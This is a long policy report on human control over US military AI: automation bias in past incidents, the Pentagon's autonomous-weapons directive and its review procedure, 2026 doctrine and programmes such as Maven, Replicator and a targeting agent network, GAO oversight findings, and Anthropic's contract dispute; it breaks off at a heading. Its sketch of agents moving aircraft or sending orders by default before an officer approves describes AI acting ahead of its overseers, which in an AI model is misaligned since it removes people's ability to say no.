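Catching half the errors matters a lot to the people who would otherwise have been hit. But a military that wants to know whether its reviewers exercise judgment also has to count the correct recommendations they reject. An officer who rejected every other case without reading it would also reject about half the errors, along with 135 of the 270 correct recommendations.

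### When approval changes the outcome

The cases and experiments suggest that a person's approval is most likely to make a difference when:

- The reviewer has enough time and attention. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, looked at the same aircraft, noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. He was not in the middle of a gun battle.
- Some of the evidence has not passed through the machine. A Patriot crew with poor communications and faulty identification equipment had little except the software's own label.
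- The reviewer knows how the system tends to fail. Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning partly because he knew the system was new, while nobody had taught the Patriot crews about misclassified aircraft.
- The reviewer can do the task without the machine and has practised on wrong recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed surprises", Hawley reports.
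- The reviewer can say no without being punished for delay, and the weapon does not fire until someone says yes.
- Somebody checks the reviewers, for example by slipping known errors into the queue during exercises and counting how many they catch.

Meeting one condition for good review is rarely enough. The adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him and the standing to speak up, but he trusted his colleagues and did not look. Even when the conditions for review are good, the whole system can fail the tracking and tracing tests, since a careful officer may be checking targets against rules that are too loose.

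Most of these conditions take time to meet, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy such software. US forces reportedly used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to cut parts of the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. A commander can choose a slower pace when a decision can wait, but a Patriot crew under heavy missile attack cannot, which is why the Defense Science Board asked for more operator control without proposing to abandon automation. A crew could use automatic fire during a large missile attack and require an operator to actively authorize firing when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles.

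People assessing a nuclear warning have little time and very few independent sources. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) cites the Patriot and Lavender systems to warn that an AI system could be wrong while its operators lack the time or information to challenge it.

### People also make fatal errors without machines

Defenders of automation can point out that human judgment has a poor record too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers.

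No AI was involved, and every source agreed. But the sources may not have been fully independent, because men who have heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see an enemy when something moves. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to judge intentions amid smoke, rubble and civilians. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or over open sea, where he thinks targets are easier to tell apart. Flight 655 and the Patriot incidents suggest limits to this view, because the sky can also be crowded with civilian and friendly aircraft.

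People make mistakes, so a person's approval does not guarantee that an attack is safe. But human error does not show that the machine should decide alone. To show that, researchers would have to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together on the same cases, and neither of the experiments above does this for real targets.

A human check can be worth having even if the machine is more accurate on average, as long as the person looks at different evidence and has time to act on it. Machines and people can fail in different patterns. The crew of the Vincennes convinced itself that it was tracking a fighter, but the captain of the Sides, a few miles away, did not think so. Two Patriot batteries running the same software, by contrast, could easily make the same mistake about the same aircraft.

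## What do Pentagon rules require for autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack they make. Its main controls apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Engineers must design it so that people can exercise judgment over its use, testers must try it in realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve many such weapons twice. These rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

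Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and the latest public version dates from January 2023. Michael Horowitz headed the office in charge of the revision and co-wrote the paper on the automation-bias experiments described above. He called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). He also said it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, partly because it now explains how to get approval.

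In 2012 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon as one that could select and engage targets without further intervention by "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version has only "an operator", but the change matters less than it seems to because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by choosing an area, a time and a type of target, so nobody has to see each target before the weapon fires. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate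 because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon is used, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Some flexibility makes sense, since a gun that defends a warship needs a different rule from a drone over a city. But an official who wants to approve a weapon can nearly always argue that its level of human judgment is appropriate. The directive's more specific duties probably constrain designers more:

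- The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.
- Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. After a software change, they have to check that the safety features still work.
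- Any AI in the weapon must follow the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of them is that people can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it says doesn't mean never engaging targets. It sets no maximum error rate. Officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same drone.

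The Pentagon has sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 an official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Its text does not require this. If an operator had to select every target, the weapon would not be autonomous by the directive's definition. The official may have been describing what the military does in practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has not said directly that it has none.

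The directive also doesn't apply to cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets, as Lavender reportedly does, would probably fall outside it, even if officers approved its recommendations in 20 seconds. Just Security argues that it is also unclear how the Pentagon would classify AI agents that plan an operation and carry out several of its steps.

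### Taking a drone through the procedure

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a 20-by-20-kilometre area for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it finds. The drone recognises launchers with a camera and machine-learning software, and it keeps searching for up to two hours even if jamming cuts its radio link.

1. **Early research.** Engineers can build and fly experimental versions without senior approval, because the reviews begin only when a programme is about to enter formal development.
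2. **Classification.** The commander chooses a type of target and the drone picks the individual launchers, so the drone is autonomous. If it could attack only one particular convoy that an operator had chosen, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior reviews.
3. **Exemptions.** Officials check whether the drone belongs to an exempt category. It doesn't, because it is a lethal weapon for attack and not for defence.
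4. **First review.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve formal development. They check that the design allows for human judgment, limits the drone's time and area, accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and minimises failures. They also need to see a test plan, a plan for following the AI principles and a preliminary legal review.
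5. **Testing.** Testers might park fuel trucks that resemble launchers in the search area, add decoys and jam the link. They also have to show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.
6. **Second review.** Before units receive the drone for operational use, a similar panel must approve it, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. This time the reviewers need test results, a complete legal review, adequate training for operators, and a way to monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use.
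7. **Use.** A commander decides where and when to launch the drone, following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The drone can then find and attack launchers without anyone's further approval.
8. **Changes.** If the Army later wants the drone to hunt air-defence vehicles, or to work over a city instead of a desert, it will probably need both reviews again.

If either panel refuses, the Army cannot go ahead. The reviewers would probably struggle most with the lost radio link, because nobody could call the drone off while the link was jammed. The designers could add a timer and a boundary that end the mission automatically. The directive does not expressly require a live link, so the reviewers would have to decide whether these limits satisfied the principle that people can deactivate a misbehaving system.

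### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the two senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disabling a drone's electronics.

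The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target equipment, not people. All four kinds must still meet the human-judgment standard and go through testing.

The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could make the exemption broad, because almost any shot fired by a robot in enemy territory could count as defence. The exemption allows only equipment to be targeted, but an attack on an enemy tank could also kill the crew inside.

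The revision also exempted weapons that defend a base from a location outside it. Breaking Defense interprets this as allowing such a weapon to keep firing after a network failure cuts off its remote supervisor. That reading is debatable, because the exemption covers only weapons designed to let an operator intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. But an operator who can normally intervene could lose that ability when it is most needed.

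The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The rest of the directive would still apply, so the service would have to test the weapon, review its legality and meet the human-judgment standard, but senior officials would not have to check that it had done so. The directive doesn't define "urgent military need" or require the Pentagon to disclose a waiver.

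It is unclear whether any weapon has completed this process. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. By January 2023, officials would not comment on specific weapons, according to the campaigner Mary Wareham.

### What changed in 2026?

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future says current practice is to keep a human in the loop. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop, and says the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

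The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon, so the drone in the example would still need both reviews. But officers train and plan from doctrine, so the chapter may affect which weapons they ask for. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That claim is about the present, so it doesn't contradict the forecast.

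President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version must respect the chain of command and meet the memorandum's general requirement that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon can keep it in the directive or drop it.

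In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the memorandum and welcomes its emphasis on accountable commanders, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The accountability clause is narrower than his praise suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but doesn't mention attacks. Other rules, including the targeting doctrine, make commanders responsible for those.

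The update was due by 3 September 2026. By early December no updated directive appeared to be public, and there were no known news reports that the Pentagon had issued one. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine, although it released both earlier versions of the directive.

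### The case for looser rules

Slow approval can also get troops killed by leaving them without a weapon that might have protected them. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on anti-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Many of these weapons would probably not need the senior reviews anyway, because they defend bases.

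Rivals may also have fewer constraints. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months and must account for what adversaries introduce. These are good reasons to revise the directive often, which the annual reviews would achieve, but they don't show that each revision should be looser.

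A more practical complaint is that the definitions are unclear. In Just Security's example, aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of tanks, which seems to count as a specific target group, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. An officer who doesn't know the answer might call off a lawful attack or allow an unlawful one. A clearer rule would help prevent both mistakes, even if it were strict.

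Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends on how its users intend to operate it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A drone used that way is semi-autonomous, though a change of settings or orders might be enough to make it autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without the necessary approval, but an inspector could not tell the difference by looking at the drone.

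There is little public evidence that the senior reviews have delayed any weapon. They could not have caused delays before 2019 if no weapon had needed a review by then. The older complaint was that officials did not know how to start a review. The 2023 revision addressed this by adding a flow chart and a working group to advise officials.

### The case for tighter rules

Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter on 12 June that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy could trick a badly tested weapon into killing people in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then restrict American bases or flights. This scenario is speculative, but decoys and false signals are ordinary methods of war, and a weapon that chooses its own targets gives an enemy more reason to use them.

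Proper testing takes time. Suppose officials will accept the missile-hunting drone if it attacks a wrong target on fewer than one flight in 1,000 (an invented standard). Even if testers see no mistakes, they need about 3,000 flights to be 95% confident that the drone meets the standard (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). At 20 flights a day, that takes 150 days. Simulations are faster, but they may leave out the things that confuse the drone in reality.

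Testing also helps only if somebody acts on the results, as the Army largely failed to do with the Patriot before the Iraq war.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets, and others process surveillance or support decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. But reviewers must confirm monitoring, among other things, before they approve an autonomous weapon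 for service.

The Pentagon is also short of people to apply its rules. The office that helps teach the responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration has proposed cutting the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds. With so few staff, the Pentagon could end up applying the rules more loosely even if the update left their wording unchanged.

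### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process, so that a defence secretary acting alone could not abolish them. It would also require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon records how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

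The supervision requirement might be the most important part. If it means supervision throughout the mission, the missile-hunting drone would violate it whenever jamming cut its link. If the drone must only allow supervision when the link works, it could comply. The bill would not ban autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology. A separate section would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

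The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would give the Pentagon more freedom. The department would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but the text specifies less about what the update must contain. Both texts are committee drafts, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and is not very worried about the update. He would still like Congress to write the central role of people into law. Nguyen, his co-author and a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wants Congress to codify the revised weapons rules once the Pentagon issues them. That would make the rules more stable, but it would also make any weaknesses in them harder to correct.

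### How does this compare with the nuclear rule?

American policy requires much more human involvement in the use of a nuclear weapon.

| | Nuclear weapon | Autonomous conventional weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use it | Only the president | A commander with authority for the mission |
| Who chooses the targets | The president, usually from prepared options | The weapon, within limits that people set |
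| What people do afterwards | Officers transmit the order and crews carry it out | Nothing, unless someone is supervising and intervenes |
| Public exceptions | None | Exempt categories and a waiver, for the senior reviews |
| Where the rule comes from | Policy statements, and section 1638 on carrying out the order | A Pentagon directive |

The directive has no separate rule for nuclear weapons. If the missile-hunting drone carried a nuclear warhead, the directive would require the same two reviews. Nuclear policy would also require a president's order, and the promise to keep a human in the loop in carrying out that order would probably prevent the drone from choosing where to detonate the warhead.

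The Senate draft would settle this more firmly by banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The word "detonation" matters because a person could launch the drone and still let it decide where the warhead explodes. The draft would not stop AI from helping to select nuclear targets, so a president could still receive a list of targets that software had largely chosen. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban such help in a separate bill.

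## What is the Pentagon building, and where do people remain in it?

The directive on autonomous weapons covers only part of what the Pentagon is building. Much of the Pentagon's AI is decision support, while its drone programmes aim to build large numbers of machines that might one day choose their own targets.

One way to identify the human role in a system is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. An officer who ignores a recommended target is in the loop if no attack follows, and only on the loop if the attack goes ahead. The same software can often work either way, and switching may only require changing the settings.

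### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. In its October 2026 report on the Pentagon's AI, the GAO describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in images and video. It helps military commands locate things and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Many users now see the results on a map alongside other intelligence in the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir.

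Engineers train this kind of software on images that people have labelled, so that it can mark a likely missile launcher in a new image and give a confidence score. Somebody also has to choose the score at which the software alerts an analyst. Lowering that threshold means fewer missed launchers but more false alarms.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are launchers, and the software flags 90 of them along with 1% of the other vehicles. The analyst then has 189 vehicles to check, 99 of which are false alarms. A careful analyst can discard those, but the ten missed launchers remain among the thousands of unflagged vehicles that nobody has been told to examine. The software also won't flag anything the engineers did not train it to find, which could include signs that civilians are present.

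If the analyst does nothing, Maven doesn't attack anything. But it strongly influences what people look at, and therefore what they can decide about.

### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of small, cheap, expendable drones and robot boats to keep pace with China. Officials insisted that people would always be in control. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms* expected that faster data processing and machine-to-machine communication would push people into supervisory roles, especially if the drones flew in swarms.

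The technology was less advanced than either group's language suggested. The Pentagon had wanted thousands of systems from its Replicator program by August 2025 but fell short, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025). Some of the drones were unfinished or only concepts when officials selected them. In exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. Palmer Luckey, founder of the drone maker Anduril, told the Journal that some very good things had come out of Replicator but agreed that the Pentagon could have been clearer about its aims.

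"Autonomous" also meant different things for different purchases. A boat that steers itself and carries only a camera is not an autonomous weapon. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that the Pentagon bought widely, normally attacks a target its operator has picked from live video, so it doesn't attack if the operator does nothing. The human role is least clear for software meant to direct many drones from different companies at once, because the Pentagon has not said publicly what the drones would do if their operator stopped responding.

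Newsmax reports that a Pentagon analysis found many of the systems vulnerable to enemy jamming of GPS and communications, which is likely in a war in the Pacific. Because jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, designers have to decide in advance whether it should then fly home, circle or carry on with its attack.

A large number of drones doesn't alone make human approval impossible. If 1,000 drones each found one possible target an hour and a person needed two minutes to review it, about 34 people working without a break could keep up. At ten targets an hour per drone, the Pentagon would need over 330 reviewers, fewer than armed forces have assigned to less important jobs. A lost radio link is a harder problem, because adding reviewers doesn't help if the drone can't reach them.

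By September 2025 the Pentagon had handed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command, which had less than two years to deliver. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the creation of a single office for unmanned systems, Williams reported in July in *Under new management* (2026). The new office took over the Group and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

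These changes may speed up buying, but they make it harder to trace who chose a drone's settings and who understood their effects. Republican congressman Don Bacon complained at a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI that the department has plenty of people in charge but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports.

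### The "AI-first" strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force in every part of the department. It set new timelines for developing AI and required officials to measure how new AI tools affect military missions. It also redefined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term since 2021 for making AI safe and trustworthy. According to the GAO, responsible AI must now use models free of supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses.

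The strategy applies to the whole department, so there is no single operator whose role it would make sense to describe. Its effect on human control will depend partly on what officials measure. An officer who stops to question a recommendation will lower the unit's score if officials count only how many targets it processes in an hour, but will raise it if they also count how many wrong recommendations people catch.

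In a speech at SpaceX that month, which KJZZ quotes, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". (An AI system is *aligned* if it does what the people responsible for it want.) His argument is plausible for software that drafts supply requests, since a clerk can correct a bad one, but much less so for software that recommends targets. Every unit with the same program may receive the same kind of mistake, and nobody can undo a strike.

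### A network of AI agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools for managing battles, supporting decisions and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, called them an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster, according to NDTV. He promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

The Pentagon has not published the design, but a simple version might work like this:

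1. One agent combines satellite images and intercepted messages and concludes that a truck is a missile launcher.
2. A second estimates how many civilians are nearby.
3. A third compares the available weapons and recommends one.
4. A fourth writes a draft order for an officer to approve.

If the officer does nothing, no strike takes place, so a person is in the loop as Stanley describes it. But the officer sees only the draft order, not the steps that led to it. If each of the four agents is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, about 11% of draft orders will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.97⁴). The officer can catch a mistake by the first agent only by checking the images and messages it used, and doing so for every order would take up much of the time the network was meant to save.

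The agents might also act before anyone approves a strike, for example by sending a drone to watch the truck or moving an aircraft within range. These steps harm nobody and may be sensible, but they could make it harder for the officer to say no. By the time the officer sees the draft order, the aircraft is in position and the launcher may be about to leave.

A time limit would change the officer's role. If the network sent each order automatically unless somebody objected within 60 seconds, an officer busy with another target would be approving strikes by default, even with the same agents and recommendations. Stanley's promise seems to rule this out, but the new targeting doctrine describes expected future systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it.

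### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. It would have some of the powers of a military service and would spread drones and robots through all the forces. A one-year effort called Project Agincourt is to prepare for the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

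Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
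| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The last date depends partly on Congress. According to National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but the Senate must confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate whatever powers he already has.

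The command doesn't have a particular weapon yet, so nobody can say what would happen if its operators did nothing. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, adapt them, and win "the cost exchange", which means spending less on attack or defence than the enemy does. The mission statement that Vincent quotes indicates what the command's leaders will have to deliver, and it doesn't mention human judgment. That omission proves little, because the directive would apply to the command's weapons anyway.

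On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster work on "autonomous fires", combat vehicles, reconnaissance and target acquisition, and several other systems, for fielding by fiscal year 2028. "Fires" is the military term for artillery, rockets and missiles. An autonomous launcher could be a truck that drives itself to a firing position and waits for a person to decide whether to attack, or one that also finds the target and shoots. The second kind would be an autonomous weapon and would probably need both senior reviews.

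#### Combat as a test

Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat", in Army Times' words. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes his method, "warfighting acquisition", as bringing operators and entrepreneurs together and moving decisions and money closer to frontline units. In a 19 October letter quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that the Pentagon would expand or cut systems based on competitions, exercises and combat performance.

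There is a good case for this. Real enemies use jamming and decoys that test ranges may not reproduce. Replicator's problems would have mattered much more if they had first appeared in a large war. Soldiers who use a drone every day are also likely to notice faults that an office in Washington would miss.

But combat is a poor way to find out how often a weapon attacks the wrong target. A unit usually learns quickly whether its drone hit a vehicle, but it may never learn who was inside, particularly behind enemy lines. If its drones destroy 50 vehicles and five of them were civilian, the unit could easily record 50 successes. Tests on a range don't have this problem, since the testers put the vehicles there and know which ones are decoys.

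It also matters who does the testing. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, so an organisation that has to field systems quickly would also judge whether they were ready.

### What is known about AI in the war against Iran?

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks that US forces used AI in the 2026 operations against Iran, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning. NDTV reports that Anthropic supplied tools on the Pentagon's classified networks for use in the operations. Both descriptions fit decision support, and neither indicates that AI chose a target or launched a weapon without a person.

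There is no public account of how many recommendations officers received from the software, how long they spent on each or how many they rejected. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether officers reviewed the recommendations carefully or approved them by habit.

During the war, a strike hit an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but no findings appear to be public, and no established evidence connects the strike with AI. The use of AI elsewhere in the war does not show that it was involved in this strike, since armed forces also hit the wrong buildings long before they had AI.

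To determine whether AI contributed to the mistake, investigators would need to know whether software proposed or ranked the target, what information it used, and what the people who approved the strike checked. If software was involved, they would also need to ask whether those people would have made the same mistake without it.

AI might also prevent some strikes on schools. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report NDTV carried, that software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This check would be cheap and fast, but it would work only if the map was current and an officer had time to act on the warning.

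### What the government's auditors found

The GAO's review gives a rare view inside these projects. Between June and August 2025 its auditors asked each of ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports these answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
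| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's output after fielding? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Have you set up oversight bodies in your guidance, or begun to? | Nine yes |

The six offices that found risks may simply be the ones that looked for them. The four that reported none may be more worrying, since any system that identifies targets has some operational risk, unless their projects were at an early stage or did something harmless. The three "don't know" answers don't mean that nobody would monitor the system, but someone responsible for a project ought to know.

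The answers auditors received show that the Pentagon's guidance on monitoring had not reached every project by mid-2025, but they can't establish how common the gap was. The sample wasn't random, because each part of the Pentagon answered for one selected project however many it had. Even if the auditors had picked ten projects at random and three had lacked a monitoring plan, the true share across the Pentagon could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, so they can't show its effect.

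In February 2026, only three of the Responsible AI Division's ten posts were filled, and officials thought the division unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. These staffing findings don't depend on the sample. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

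The gaps affect the people who are supposed to supervise the software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the review, the Marine Corps told the auditors that responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data or algorithms. An officer who doesn't know what a model was trained on will find it hard to guess when it might be wrong.

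The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

### Is a person always in the loop?

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The public record only partly supports this claim for the programmes described here.

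| Programme | What the software does | What a person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Finds and labels objects | Checks them and decides what to do | No attack |
| Switchblade 600, bought under Replicator | Flies to the target | Normally picks the target | No attack |
| Replicator's swarm software | Is meant to find targets and coordinate drones | Not public | Not public |
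| Agent network | Combines information and supports targeting | Makes each targeting decision, according to Stanley | No attack, if the Pentagon builds it as he describes |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

The official did not say which decisions count as "critical". Approving a strike surely does, but setting the score at which Maven alerts an analyst may not, although it affects what analysts find every day. Ship-defence guns in automatic mode are also a difficult case because their operators are only on the loop, though the Pentagon could reply that the guns' older software isn't AI.

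The Pentagon also lacks a complete list of its AI uses, which makes it hard to vouch for all of them. It had recorded 378 by February 2026, and officials told the GAO that the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes.

The Pentagon could make its claim much easier to check without revealing how its weapons work. For each type of system, it could publish what happens when an operator doesn't respond and whether the system may continue an attack after losing contact. It could give Congress the more sensitive figures, such as how many recommendations officers reject and how often those rejections turn out to be right.

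## Can an AI supplier insist on human control?

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons bind only the Pentagon, which can change them. Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, tried to set a firmer limit by contract, forbidding the military to use its model Claude in weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain, and in December 2026 the two were still in court.

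### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the terms. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude in ways that ordinary customers may not, such as for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

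These limits were only promises, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the contract. If an officer had used Claude to run an unsupervised attack drone, the company might have learned of it from press reports.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make his objection to surveillance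 more pressing.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. This limits the use of autonomous weapons only loosely, because no American statute requires a person to approve each attack. Such a contract therefore leaves most of the decision about human control to the Pentagon.

### What did Amodei say about the missile?

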